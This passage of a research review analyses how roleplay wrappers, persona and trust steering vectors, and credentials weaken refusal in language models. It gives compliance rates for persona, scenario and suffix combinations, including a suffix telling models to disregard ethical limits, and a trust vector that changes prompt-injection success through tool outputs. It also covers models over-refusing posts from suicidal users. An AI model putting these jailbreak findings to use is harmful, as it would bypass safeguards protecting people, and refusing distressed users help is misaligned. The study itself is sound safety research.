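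It's also unclear what the difference at the request reflects. A harmful request and its benign match contain different words, so activations at those words will differ whether or not the model represents either request as dangerous. The team sensibly declines to assign the shrinkage or the turn a meaning it hasn't validated separately.

A shrinking difference between the harmful and benign prompts also doesn't show which one moved. The harmful prompt may have moved toward the benign side, or the benign prompt may have moved toward the harmful side, since the wrappers surround every request with adversaries, threats and classified briefings that could make it look suspicious. The replies give some support to the second possibility. When the team combined the scenario with the task and rules, a judge model labelled 32 to 43% of the replies to *benign* requests as harmful compliance. The team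 can't tell from these counts whether the wrapper led the models to produce unsafe material that nobody had asked for or the judge misread defensive content.

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) compares the direction that a roleplay wrapper adds to a harmful prompt with the refusal direction. The cosine similarity between the two was negative in every non-transformer model tested, as one would expect if roleplay suppresses refusal, but positive in the transformers, where the wrapper apparently moved harmful prompts toward refusal. The transformer result could still be consistent with low transfer. If a wrapper raised a harmful prompt's projection onto the refusal direction from 8 to 9 and its benign match's from 1 to 8, the gap would fall from 7 to 1 even though both prompts had moved toward refusal. This is only a possible reconciliation, because the two studies used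 different wrappers and models. Reporting the harmful and benign projections separately, alongside the gap, would test it.

Removing the system message could also explain some of the fall in transfer, if it affected harmful requests more than benign ones. An effect that was the same for both would cancel out, because each difference compares two prompts from the same condition.

### Persona, scenario and suffix

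To find out which parts of the wrappers matter, the team split each wrapper into three. The persona assigns the role. The scenario introduces the request as something that happens within the situation. The suffix follows the request and contains the task, the rules and the output instructions. The team ran all eight combinations of these parts on 257 AdvBench and 200 HarmBench requests. The percentages are averages across the three 2024 models and the four wrappers. "Other" covers replies that neither refuse nor give usable harmful help.

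| Text around the request | Harmful compliance | Refusal | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 | 78.0 | 8.1 |
| Persona | 17.7 | 73.3 | 9.0 |
| Scenario | 19.3 | 64.0 | 16.7 |
| Suffix | 26.4 | 64.6 | 9.0 |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5 | 23.6 | 25.8 |
| Persona and suffix | 50.9 | 40.3 | 8.8 |
| Scenario and suffix | 65.8 | 23.7 | 10.5 |
| All three | 80.2 | 4.4 | 15.4 |

Giving the assistant a role had very little effect by itself, raising harmful compliance by less than 4 points and lowering refusal by less than 5. This is the study's closest test of a bare professional identity, though the role is the assistant's rather than the user's. The result gives no reason to expect a large effect from a job title that nothing else in the prompt supports.

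The parts had far larger effects in combination. The scenario added 5.4 points of harmful compliance to a plain request, but $65.8 - 26.4 = 39.4$ points to one that already had the suffix. The suffix added 12.5 points to a plain request and 46.5 to one that already had the scenario. With Qwen3 included, the scenario added 38.4 points to a request with the suffix, the suffix added 53.7 to one with the scenario, and the persona added 12.4 to one with both.

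The persona matters more than that last figure alone would suggest. In the three older models, it added 31.2 points to harmful compliance when only the scenario was present and 24.5 when only the suffix was. With both present, compliance is already 65.8% before the persona is added, which leaves less room for an increase. The same limit probably explains why, without the persona, the scenario and suffix together raise compliance by 35.0 points more than the sum of their separate effects (across four models), but with it, by 9.2 points less than that sum.

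Harmful compliance also differed between combinations with almost identical refusal rates. Persona with scenario was refused 23.6% of the time and scenario with suffix 23.7%, but the second produced 15 points more harmful compliance. Without a suffix to specify a document, more of the replies were harmless or useless. In such a case, a projection onto the refusal direction might predict the refusal rate well but be a poor measure of how dangerous the answers are.

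The suffix is the hardest part to interpret because it combines so many instructions. It requires a particular format, which can suppress refusal even without a role, as *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* found with multiple-choice questions. It also tells the model to disregard ethical limits. The team always added or removed these instructions together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributes.

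The labels are another weak point. The judge, GPT-5.1, marked 9,302 of the 58,496 replies as uncertain, including 8,001 it had classed as harmful compliance. The team calculated how far each effect could shift if every uncertain or "other" label were wrong in the least favourable way. The effects of the scenario and the suffix would stay positive, at no less than 9.9 and 17.9 points respectively. The persona's effect could be anywhere from −26.5 to +46.3 points, and the interactions could also change sign. Such one-sided errors are very unlikely, but the scenario and suffix results are clearly more reliable than the others.

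### Restoring and removing refusal

The scores show that low transfer correlates with compliance. To test for causation, the team edited activations at the start of the assistant turn without changing the prompts.

In the test they call repair, they added the difference that the wrapper had removed, $\mathbf{r} - \boldsymbol{\delta}$, to the activations of wrapped harmful requests. In the invented example, this vector would be $(6, 8) - (2, 0) = (4, 8)$. In the opposite test, they ablated the component along $\mathbf{r}$ on plain harmful requests. In the three 2024 models, the best repair for each wrapper brought refusal back to 71–100%. The best ablation stopped 55–97% of the plain refusals.

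These figures overstate the effect to expect on new requests, because the team tested the vectors on the same requests it used to define them and reported the best result from a search over layers and strengths. The tests are good evidence that activations at the assistant start can control refusal, as Arditi and colleagues had already shown in other models, but weak evidence about the size of the effect.

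The results were less consistent for Qwen3, the newest of the four models. On AdvBench, repair restored refusal almost completely for the red-team and historical wrappers but raised it by only 0.2 points for the military wrapper. Ablation lowered plain refusals by only 6.4 points, so the measured difference accounts for much less of ordinary refusal in Qwen3 than in the other models, at least when only one layer is edited.

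Repair adds one fixed vector that pushes a prompt toward refusal. Adding that vector to both a harmful prompt and its benign match leaves the difference between them unchanged at that layer, so repair doesn't restore the lost distinction. It would probably push benign prompts toward refusal too.

The team's tests of individual wrapper parts support this. They used 258 AdvBench pairs that the team had not used to choose the settings. The team kept a given part in the prompt but shifted activations at the assistant start toward their average in prompts without that part. The next table shows the effect, in percentage points, of undoing the scenario this way when the prompt contained both the scenario and the suffix.

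| Model | Harmful compliance | Refusal of harmful requests | Refusal of benign requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −54.5 | +59.2 | +33.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −71.7 | +74.6 | +87.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −36.5 | +36.1 | +13.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | −13.2 | +13.9 | +0.3 |

In all four models, activations associated with the scenario causally influenced harmful compliance. But editing these activations made Gemma refuse nearly nine in ten benign requests, so much of the edit's effect was unrelated to harm. The edit was more selective in Llama, though hardly selective enough to serve as a defence, and the researchers don't propose using any of these edits that way.

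The effects also vary widely around these averages. The same type of edit lowered Llama's harmful compliance by 25 to 91 points, depending on the wrapper and layer. Undoing the persona had little effect in three of the models but lowered harmful compliance by 16 points in Gemma. When the persona was present, undoing the scenario still lowered harmful compliance by 68.1 points in Gemma but barely changed it in Qwen3 (+0.4).

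### Does the wrapper's effect lie along the refusal direction?

The first version of the study tested this question more directly in the three 2024 models. The team measured how the harmful–benign difference changed between the complete wrapper and a rearranged version, which kept the role, task and rules but put the request last. They then subtracted that change from the activations at the assistant start for held-out requests in the complete wrapper. Refusal rose from 0.6% to 78.6%. Random vectors of the same length changed average refusal by at most 1.2 points, and the same edit at the end of the request raised it by only 1.8 points.

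Next they split the edit into a component along the ordinary refusal direction, which they had taken from plain requests, and a remainder perpendicular to it. In this follow-up, which used one fixed setting per model, the complete edit raised refusal by 42.5 points, and the component along the refusal direction alone raised it by 38.3. The equivalent edit targeting the scenario raised refusal by 27.7 points, and its component along the refusal direction alone raised it by 25.3. About nine tenths of the restored refusal therefore came from movement along the refusal direction.

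That supports the idea that roleplay acts through the refusal direction, but less strongly than it may appear to. Adding enough of this direction makes a model refuse even harmless requests, so it could restore refusal whatever had removed it. The split does rule out the possibility that the edit worked mainly through some unrelated disturbance.

In one non-transformer model, *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* finds that refusal and persona need separate treatment. Amplifying the refusal direction at one layer left 38.0% of roleplay attacks successful, removing only the direction the roleplay wrapper added left 79.5%, and doing both left 17.5%. Removing the wrapper's direction evidently wasn't enough to restore refusal, but it helped once the refusal signal was stronger. The wrapper's direction pointed partly away from refusal in that model (a cosine of −0.30), so these results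 may not hold in transformers.

### Replacing the outputs of attention heads

Chowdhury and colleagues also looked for the parts of the network that produce the effect, though only in Llama-3.1-8B with the red-team wrapper and AdvBench. They ran the same request with and without the wrapper, then replaced the outputs of chosen attention heads in the wrapped run with those from the unwrapped run.

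For the scenario, replacing three heads in a single layer lowered harmful compliance on held-out requests by 56.2 points and raised refusal by 62.8. For the suffix, replacing three heads in an earlier layer lowered harmful compliance by 29.5 points, and replacing one MLP lowered it by 33.3. Copying in the opposite direction had less effect. Inserting the scenario heads' outputs into the prompt without the scenario raised harmful compliance by 20.5 points, and inserting the suffix heads' outputs raised it by 1.2. Changing these heads can do much to restore refusal, but it isn't sufficient to reproduce the wrapper's whole effect.

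The random controls gave inconsistent results. Of three randomly drawn groups of heads in the scenario layer, one had almost no effect, one raised harmful compliance by 16.3 points, and the third lowered it by 37.2 points. The third group happened to include one of the three selected heads, the one with the largest individual effect in earlier tests. That head may therefore account for much of the effect.

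Replacement was much more selective than the averaged edits. Swapping the scenario heads changed the refusal of benign requests by at most 0.4 points, probably because each request received outputs from its own run without the scenario, whereas an averaged edit shifts harmful and benign requests in the same way. Few benign requests were refused, but even before the edit only 14.3% of the benign replies were useful, because the wrapper had already disrupted so many of them.

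It is still unclear what the heads compute, but they seem to respond both to a prompt's wording and to whether it tells the model to carry out an activity or analyse it. Llama refused all the sampled requests when told to carry out the activity and often complied when told to analyse it. Copying the heads' outputs from the carry-out prompts into the analysis prompts lowered harmful compliance by 44 to 59 points. Copying them between two differently worded analysis prompts also changed compliance, by −12.5 points in one case and +25.0 in another, although this should have had no effect if the heads responded only to the type of instruction.

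Chowdhury and colleagues also tested whether the suffix MLP works through the suffix heads in the later layer. If it did, restoring those heads to their original outputs should have weakened the MLP's effect. Restoring them made no difference, whereas restoring a random group of heads weakened the effect slightly. The team showed that edits at the assistant start change refusal and that transfer is lower when refusal reverses. They didn't show that the wrapper changes refusal by lowering transfer, and they don't claim that reduced transfer is how roleplay succeeds.

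### A larger model, reasoning, and the character of the role

The red-team wrapper reduced refusals much less in a larger model from the same family. On AdvBench, it lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3.1-70B (2024) from 95.0% to 64.8%, while the 8B version's rate fell from 87.9% to 8.5%. The larger model's transfer score was again lower for requests it answered harmfully (0.067) than for those it still refused (0.174). The pattern also appeared with program-generated roleplay prompts, although the team tested only 50 requests per model and didn't compare successes with failures for those prompts.

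Reasoning before answering gave Qwen3 little protection. With thinking switched on, it still gave harmful answers to 91.1% of wrapped AdvBench requests and 87.9% of wrapped HarmBench requests. The low transfer score describes Qwen3 before it reasons, so the model could in principle have recovered while reasoning.

Qin, Lian and colleagues, in *Knowing-but-Doing* (2026), report roleplay experiments in which models noted the safety risk in their reasoning and then complied with the harmful request. This is a behavioural parallel to high retention with low transfer, and it doesn't rely on interpreting a difference between activations. They also found that malicious personas increased unsafe compliance, while benign ones made the models behave more safely than they did without a role. Professional framing may therefore have opposite effects depending on the profession and how the prompt describes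 it, and averaging over several roles could hide both effects.

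## Can context reduce refusal without lowering the refusal projection?

Chowdhury and colleagues could restore refusal by pushing activations at the assistant start back toward refusal, but this doesn't show how the context had reduced it, which could have happened in three ways. Context may lower a refusal signal that has already formed. It may stop the signal from forming, for example because the model represents the user as trustworthy and doesn't treat the request as one to refuse. Or it may leave the signal intact but stop later layers from turning it into a refusal.

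These possibilities predict different projections as the request passes through the layers. In the first few layers there is little to compare, because the signal hasn't formed for any request. The differences appear after that, as in this table of invented projections:

| | Middle layer | Later layer | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| No context | 6 | 8 | Refusal |
| Signal lowered | 6 | 2 | Answer |
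| Signal never formed | 1 | 2 | Answer |
| Expression blocked | 6 | 8 | Answer |

Context can reduce refusal without lowering the refusal projection only through blocked expression, where the refusal signal remains but is kept from producing a refusal. Measuring the projection only at the later layer would detect this case, but it couldn't distinguish a signal that formed and was then lowered from one that never formed.

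The later layer can't be too close to the end of the network, though, because a direction there may mostly reflect the wording of a refusal. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* found that in Gemma 2 9B (2024), removing a component tied to harmful requests affected only those requests at layer 20, but at layer 31 it also affected requests about the model itself. The paper suggests that the later layer carries the wording of the refusal more than the category of the request.

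A high projection is also ambiguous if a model has several refusal directions, because context could lower the projection along directions that weren't measured. The PAIR prompts that Chua and colleagues tested in Llama-3.1-8B come closest so far to showing blocked expression, but we can't tell whether the refusal signal was intact without the projections for the same requests asked plainly.

### A vector for trusting the user

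If context can stop the refusal signal from forming, changing how much the model trusts its user should reduce refusal even without editing the refusal direction. Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of this kind in *TrustMI*, where they define trust as the assistant's willingness to act on a claim it can't check.

One way to build a trust vector is to contrast conversations in which a trusted user gets an answer with conversations in which a distrusted user gets a refusal. Because trust and compliance always occur together in these conversations, the resulting vector might be little more than the refusal direction with its sign reversed.

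One control is a second dataset in which the trusted user still seems responsible and the distrusted one still seems manipulative, but the assistant refuses both. If a vector from this dataset reduces refusal, the effect can't come from the difference between answering and refusing. The vector could still reflect differences in how the assistant refuses, such as being more polite to people it trusts.

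Lasnier and colleagues used the opposite control, in which the assistant helps in both replies. They had Claude Opus 5 write 2,000 conversations, each with a trusting and a distrusting reply to the same message. In one, the user says a manufacturer's email gives a new torque for some bolts. The trusting reply accepts the number, and the distrusting reply tells the user to use it only if the updated sheet confirms it.

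The team trained one vector for each layer on 1,800 of these pairs, leaving the model's weights unchanged. They trained the vectors so that adding them made the trusting reply more likely and subtracting them made the distrusting reply more likely. The vectors act on the user's message, before the model begins its reply, so they could in principle change how the model represents the user.

The team then tried the vectors on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks that require tools. They steered every user message and tool output. The table shows the percentage of 176 harmful tasks that each model refused.

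| Model | Steered toward distrust | No steering | Steered toward trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B (2026) | 55.9 | 51.1 | 42.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B (2026) | 37.5 | 35.4 | 33.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 12.9 | 8.1 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B (2024) | 70.1 | 44.9 | 6.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B (2025) | 55.1 | 61.0 | 46.6 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B (2025) | 55.9 | 51.3 | 39.2 |

Steering toward trust reduced refusal in all six models, with drops ranging from 1.7 points in the larger Qwen model to 38.8 in the larger Llama. The vectors' training data contained no refusals, so this is fairly good evidence that refusal can fall for reasons other than a learned preference for complying over refusing.

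It's less clear that this something is a view of the user. In a separate benchmark, the user is honest and an attacker hides instructions in a tool's output. Steering both the user's messages and the tool outputs toward distrust cut the attack's success rate against Qwen3.5-9B from 14.3% to 1.1%, but steering only the user's messages raised it to 21.2%. The vector seems to control how much the model relies on any text it is added to, which may include the user's claims. As with the persona vectors of Ghandeharioun and colleagues, adding it to the activations may also have a larger effect than a sentence from the user would.

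### Why a right angle settles little

To rule out the possibility that a trust vector simply cancels the refusal signal, a researcher can remove the part of the vector that lies along the refusal direction:

$$v_\perp = v - (\hat{r} \cdot v)\,\hat{r}.$$

If the added vector $v$ has length 10 and a cosine similarity of −0.3 with the refusal direction $\hat{r}$, its component along $\hat{r}$ is −3. Removing that component leaves $v_\perp$, which has length $\sqrt{100 - 9} \approx 9.5$. Adding $v_\perp$ doesn't directly change the refusal projection, so if it still reduces refusal, the reduction can't be due to the added vector lowering the projection at that layer.

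The trust vectors had almost no overlap with the refusal direction to remove. Lasnier and colleagues compared them with difference-in-means refusal directions in Qwen3.5-9B, OLMo-3-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The cosine similarity, averaged over layers, was below 0.02 in magnitude, and it didn't exceed 0.11 at any layer. Even at 0.11, removing the overlap would leave $\sqrt{1 - 0.11^2} \approx 99.4\%$ of the vector's length. Steering toward trust lowered refusal by 5 to 14 points in these three models. Lasnier and colleagues didn't report the comparison for Llama-3.1-70B, where the effect was by far the largest.

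But adding a perpendicular vector preserves the projection only at the layer where it is added:

$$\hat{r} \cdot (x + v_\perp) = \hat{r} \cdot x.$$

Every later layer computes its output from the whole activation, including $v_\perp$, so it can mix directions that were perpendicular. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* found this kind of mixing when removing such directions. Suppose a request normally projects to 2 at layer 10 and to 8 at layer 20. Adding $v_\perp$ at layer 10 leaves the projection there at 2, but a later attention head or MLP might detect a trusted user from $v_\perp$ and write less along the refusal direction. The projection at layer 20 could then be 3, as we'd expect if trust stopped the refusal signal from forming. A right angle between the vectors at layer 10 therefore doesn't show that refusal fell without the projection falling at a later layer.

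Lasnier and colleagues didn't report the refusal projection in later layers after adding the trust vectors. The cosines between these vectors and the refusal direction make direct cancellation unlikely, especially in Qwen3.5-9B, where the vectors for the user's message had a slightly positive average cosine and so would, if anything, have moved activations toward refusal. The cosines aren't enough to determine whether the refusal signal never formed, was reduced in later layers, or stayed high without producing a refusal.

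A small cosine can also hide a large shift in the refusal projection, because activations may vary very little along the refusal direction. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found that the direction's variance in OLMo-3 was in the lowest tenth among comparable random directions. If the projections of ordinary requests have a standard deviation of 0.5, adding a vector of length 20 whose cosine with the refusal direction is −0.05 lowers the projection by 1, or two standard deviations.

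A large angle between two vectors also doesn't prove that they act through different mechanisms. Lasnier and colleagues trained a second set of vectors to act on the assistant's reply. Its cosine similarity with the first set was between −0.06 and 0.17 across the six models, yet both sets changed trust in much the same way. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* likewise found that adding any of several geometrically distinct refusal directions worked like turning up the same control.

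For a behavioural comparison, the team steered the three smaller models with the refusal direction itself. This reduced harmful behaviour whether they added or subtracted the direction, but it badly damaged Qwen3.5-9B, whose score on benign tasks fell from 68.6% to 27.4% with one sign and to 4.8% with the other. The trust vectors did much less damage. However, the team added the refusal direction at a single layer while the model was writing, and the trust vectors at every layer while it was reading. Some of the contrast probably comes from this difference.

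### A persona that may block refusal

The main evidence for blocked expression comes from *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*. The paper divides refusal into three stages: the model detects harm, the refusal signal builds up, and late layers express it. It argues that a compliant persona acts at the last stage.

The persona vector represents the assistant's persona rather than the user's. The team built it by comparing system instructions to be direct and complete with instructions to be evasive, suspicious or unwilling to answer, so one side of the comparison already contained instructions to refuse. The team also extracted vectors for a user persona, but it used them only to set the length of the vectors it added and never steered with them in the refusal experiments.

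The team added the assistant vector at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and ran both models on 313 harmful prompts from the StrongREJECT benchmark. In Llama, refusal fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, but the team classified only 42.2% of the replies as bypasses, meaning that they contained no refusal phrase and at least one of two automatic judges rated them harmful. The team classified the remaining 56.2% as "degenerate", meaning that they were neither refusals nor bypasses.

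The team describes degenerate replies as typically incoherent or off topic, but the category may also include safe, evasive answers. Even without steering, 25.9% of Qwen's replies were degenerate. With steering, both models still answered all 50 benign test prompts coherently, so steering hadn't broken them in general. Still, treating every non-refusal as harmful help would greatly overstate how much of it the persona produced.

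The paper concludes from the small cosine similarities between the persona and refusal vectors (−0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen) that direct cancellation can't explain the fall in refusal, because a vector that cancelled the signal would have a cosine near −1. That doesn't follow. The change in projection depends on the length of the added vector $a$ as well as its angle:

$$\Delta p = \hat{r} \cdot a = \lVert a \rVert \cos\theta.$$

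Suppose a harmful request has a projection of 6 on the refusal direction. Adding a vector of length 10 whose cosine with that direction is −0.18 lowers the projection by 1.8, to 4.2. A vector of length 33.3 with the same cosine lowers it by $33.3 \times 0.18 \approx 6$, to about zero, even though most of the vector is perpendicular to the refusal direction. The paper doesn't report the refusal projection during steering, so steering could have cancelled it in this way.

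### What removing the persona shows

In its main causal test, the team added the persona vector and then removed the component of the activations along that vector, at the same layer or a different one. The team also tried adding the refusal direction alongside the persona vector. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts refused.

| Intervention | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
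| None | 97.4 | 69.0 |
| Persona added | 1.6 | 31.9 |
| Persona added, removed two layers earlier | 1.9 | 28.1 |
| Persona added, removed at the same layer | 96.8 | 67.1 |
| Persona added, removed two layers later | 85.9 | 75.7 |
| Persona added, removed four layers later | 49.8 | 38.3 |
| Persona added, random direction removed two layers later | 1.6 | 32.3 |
| Persona added, refusal direction added at an earlier layer | 2.6 | 23.0 |
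| Persona added, refusal direction added two layers later | 42.8 | 69.6 |

The paper highlights the 96.8% for Llama, but this result is nearly guaranteed. If $\hat{v}$ is the persona vector scaled to length one and the team adds $a\hat{v}$ to an activation $h$, removing the component along $\hat{v}$ straight afterwards gives

$$h + a\hat{v} - \big(\hat{v} \cdot (h + a\hat{v})\big)\hat{v} = h - (\hat{v} \cdot h)\,\hat{v}.$$

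The added vector is removed completely before it can affect any other part of the model, leaving the original activation without its own persona component. The result therefore shows that Llama can refuse without that component at this layer, but not how adding more of it suppresses refusal. The failure of removal two layers earlier doesn't explain the suppression either, because the vector hadn't been added yet.

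Removing the persona component two layers later is a better test, because the intervening layers had processed the vector and could have passed its effects on to other directions. Removal at this point still brought refusal back to 85.9% in Llama, so most of the effect depended on the component still being present after those layers. Removal after four layers restored only about half of Llama's refusals. This is good evidence that the added persona acts in a narrow band of late layers.

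The return of refusal after the persona vector is removed isn't good evidence that the refusal signal remained high. The persona vector has a component pointing away from refusal, so removing it also removes the fall in projection it caused. In the invented example, removing the vector of length 33.3 would raise the refusal projection by 6. Refusal would therefore return whether the persona had blocked the signal's effect or cancelled the signal itself. Removing the random direction doesn't restore refusal, but that direction has no comparable component, so this result doesn't distinguish the two explanations either.

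The results of adding the refusal direction are also ambiguous. The paper takes the contrast between early and late addition as evidence that suppression happens after the refusal signal forms. But a persona vector added later could cancel a signal strengthened at an early layer. With early addition in Llama, 95.8% of the replies counted as bypasses, yet a judge that scored harmful information from 0 to 3 gave them an average of 0.01. Llama Guard labelled 98.1% of them unsafe, while the StrongREJECT judge gave an average score of 0.8%. These replies weren't ordinary harmful answers, and the paper allows that early addition may cause a separate failure.

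The choice of layer also limits the conclusion. The team added the persona vector after the layer at which it had checked that the refusal direction could induce refusal, so the vector couldn't change what earlier layers had already computed. A persona described at the start of a prompt would be present from the first layers, so it could influence refusal earlier, even if the steering experiment shows only a late effect.

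A more decisive experiment would add only the part of the persona vector perpendicular to the refusal direction and record the projection onto that direction in every later layer. If the projection stayed at its usual level while refusal fell sharply, that would be strong evidence that the persona blocks the refusal signal from affecting the output. The study shows that an assistant persona can suppress refusal late in the network, but not that the refusal signal remains when this happens.

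### When an affirmation restores the meaning but not the refusal

*Question, Then Affirm* (Xu, Wang and Zhu, 2026) comes closer to the required test, although its prompts contain no stated user context. It studies requests to an image generator for signs that turn a harmful claim into a question, which withdraws the endorsement, and then add an affirmative mark beside it, which restores the endorsement. The 300 requests were chosen because gpt-image-2 had failed to return an image for the direct statement. The generator later returned images for 16.3% of the direct statements and 43.3% of the affirmed questions.

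The study reproduced the pattern in text with an open model, Qwen3.5-VL-27B (2026), because gpt-image-2 couldn't be inspected. Across 108 matched sets, the model refused 29.6% of the statements, 8.3% of the questions and 19.4% of the affirmed questions. The affirmation restored only some of the lost refusals, even though replies to the affirmed questions treated the original claim as endorsed.

The internal tests used 13 sets in which the model refused the statement but neither of the other versions. Let $z(P)$ be the activations for the statement at one late layer, over the tokens at the end of the prompt, and $z(QA)$ those for the affirmed question. The difference left after the affirmation is

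$$m = z(P) - z(QA).$$

Adding $m$ to the affirmed question's activations restored refusal in 12 of the 13 cases, as expected, because $z(QA) + m$ equals $z(P)$. A more useful test split $m$ into a part along the change caused by the question form and a part perpendicular to that change. The first part restored refusal in 11 cases, while the perpendicular part and random vectors restored it in none.

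Xu and colleagues then asked whether this effective part worked through the refusal direction. When they removed its component along that direction at the last two tokens, the remainder restored refusal in only 1 case instead of 11. In the later layers, the shift from statement to question had a cosine similarity of about −0.6 with the refusal direction. A vector with that cosine keeps $\sqrt{1 - 0.6^2} = 0.8$ of its length after the overlap is removed, so the loss of length alone is unlikely to explain why the remainder restored fewer refusals.

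A further test used the plain questions, which had lower projections than the affirmed ones. Adding the same effective vector restored refusal in none of the 13. When the team also moved the activations along the refusal direction to close the gap, refusal returned in 11, while an equally long push in a random direction restored it in only 1. So the distance the activations had moved along the refusal direction strongly affected whether the model refused.

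Turning the statement into a question lowered the projection in 99 of 105 other sets. The affirmation then recovered 63% of the drop. Refusal also recovered only partly, so the projection fits the behaviour well. This suggests that the refusal signal was lower, rather than still high but not expressed. It doesn't show whether the signal formed and then fell or never fully formed.

Xu and colleagues built the refusal direction by comparing refused and answered prompts in a separate set of statements and questions. If the model refused statements more often in that set, as it did in the 108 matched sets, the refused group contained more statements and the direction partly reflects the grammatical difference. Some of the cosine of −0.6 could come from that difference. Extracting the direction from ordinary harmful and harmless requests would avoid this problem. The team also selected the 13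 cases by their outcome, so we can't use them to estimate how often the same mechanism operates.

### An experiment that could separate the possibilities

The same method would work for a user's credential. A researcher would start with harmful requests that the model refuses on their own but answers after the user states a relevant credential, and would use matched benign requests and irrelevant statements as controls. They would extract the refusal direction at every layer from separate prompts, with and without similar context, and record each request's projection onto it at the start of the assistant's turn.

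Raw projections aren't comparable across layers, because activations and the differences between them usually grow with depth. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the unscaled compliant-persona vector was about 12 times as long at the final layer as at the layer where the team added it. *EmoRSS* divides a projection by the standard deviation of projections for regular requests. Doing this separately at each layer would put the projections on a common scale.

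The resulting curves would show which row of the first table each request resembles, but they would still be only a correlation. To test causation, the researcher could hold the projection of the request with the credential, $\hat{r} \cdot h$, at the value it had without one, $p_0$:

$$h' = h + (p_0 - \hat{r} \cdot h)\,\hat{r}.$$

In the invented table, a request whose signal was lowered projects to 2 at the later layer with context and 8 without it, so the edit would add 6 along the refusal direction and change nothing else. If the model then refused, the low projection was probably what had let it answer. If it still answered with the projection held at 8 from that layer onward, something other than a low projection must have blocked the refusal. Holding the benign match at its own original level is an important check, because if the model refused that request too, the edit would be causing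 refusals in general instead of undoing the credential's effect.

The researcher could test whether the credential lowers the refusal signal or prevents it from forming by restoring the projection only at the middle layer and letting the later layers run normally. If the signal never formed, this edit would raise the projection from 1 to 6, and later layers should raise it further, toward 8. If the credential lowers the signal after it forms, the projection at the middle layer is already 6, so the edit would change nothing and the projection would still fall in later layers. If the edit raised the projection but it then fell in later layers, that would mean the credential acts at both stages.

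Models that reason before answering need an additional control. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that chain of thought disrupts simple steering of refusal in a distilled Llama model of this kind. If a credential changes the reasoning, the model might answer even after the edit restores the refusal projection, and the result would look like blocked expression. Running the edit once with the reasoning from the plain request and once with the reasoning from the request with the credential would show how much of the change comes through the reasoning text.

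## Do a user's distress and clinical guidance act through the refusal direction?

Most people who tell a model about themselves aren't trying to get a harmful answer, and some are refused help they should get. Someone who writes that they want to die is usually looking for support, not instructions. *Risk and Refusal* investigates whether models refuse such people through the same direction that produces refusals of harmful requests, whether guidance written with clinicians works by changing the projection onto that direction, and whether suppressing it leads to good replies.

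### What the study varied

The team used 1,504 posts from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts, 1,500 posts from a self-harm dataset and 243 posts from X. It gave each post to eight models with and without two additions to the prompt:

- Labels describing the post, such as loneliness or feeling like a burden. A classifier produced them for the Reddit posts, and human annotators for the others.
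- A protocol developed with clinicians. In the most serious cases, it tells the model to express concern, give a crisis line, encourage contact with a trusted person and ask whether the writer is safe. It also forbids general advice.

The deployer adds both the labels, which contain information about the writer, and the protocol, which gives the model instructions. The writers' statements about themselves are the same in all four prompts, so the study can't show how far a disclosure moves a message along the refusal direction. The prompts also instruct the model to respond to "the following post", so it may treat the writer as a third party rather than its user.

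A GPT-5-nano judge counted a reply as a refusal if it explicitly refused, only sent the person elsewhere, or consisted of generic sympathy. A second GPT-5-nano judge checked for 29 faults, including missed signs of danger, false information, agreement with harmful beliefs and overconfidence. The table shows the percentage of replies to the Reddit posts that counted as refusals or had at least one fault, for the two models that refused most often.

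| Added to the prompt | Phi-4-mini (2025): refusals | Phi-4-mini: faults | Llama-3.1-8B (2024): refusals | Llama-3.1-8B: faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.5 | 49.3 | 12.9 | 55.5 |
| Labels | 18.6 | 59.4 | 1.2 | 71.8 |
| Protocol | 10.7 | 5.2 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Both | 0.7 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 2.7 |

The labels nearly eliminated Llama's refusals but made its replies worse. With the labels, Gemma-3-27B (2025) missed signs of distress in 6.2% of its replies to the X posts, down from 11.9%, but the share with inaccurate information rose from 13.6% to 63.2%. The inaccuracies included dubious support resources and inappropriate advice to escalate. Some models rarely refused but still did badly. For example, MedGemma-1.5-4B (2026) refused 0.7% of the Reddit posts, but 63.9% of its replies had a fault.

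The protocol alone significantly reduced faults in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, and the protocol with the labels did so in all 24. Part of this improvement may come from overlap between the protocol and the rating scheme, since the protocol instructs the model to address suicide risk and the scheme penalises replies that miss it. In the most serious cases, the protocol also requires a short reply without advice, which leaves less room for error. The ratings don't show whether people in crisis would find these replies more helpful.

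### Refusals of disclosures use the general direction

The team computed the refusal direction as the difference in mean activations between 255 harmful and 255 harmless instructions, after removing harmful ones that mentioned suicide or self-harm. Projections onto this direction separated explicit refusals of the Reddit posts from engaged replies with an AUC of 0.90 in Phi and 0.93 in Llama. On the other two datasets, the AUC ranged from 0.73 to 0.88. The other four open models refused too few posts for most of these tests. In one of those models, gpt-oss-20b (2025), the projection did no better than chance on one dataset.

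To test causation, the team ablated the direction on the posts each model had refused and an equal number it had engaged with. The next table gives percentages of replies to the Reddit posts.

| Reply | Phi, unchanged | Phi, ablated | Llama, unchanged | Llama, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit refusal | 19.7 | 0.5 | 18.6 | 0.0 |
| Only a referral or generic sympathy | 15.6 | 18.1 | 15.4 | 0.3 |
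| Names the suicide or self-harm risk | 49.8 | 38.4 | 73.7 | 52.6 |
| At least one fault | 44.7 | 71.4 | 48.2 | 71.9 |

Ablating a random direction had much smaller effects, so explicit refusals of these posts depend on the general refusal direction. Because harmfulness and refusal have separate representations, this doesn't mean that the models represent the posts as harmful requests. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports the same separation in GPT-OSS, which reasons before it answers.

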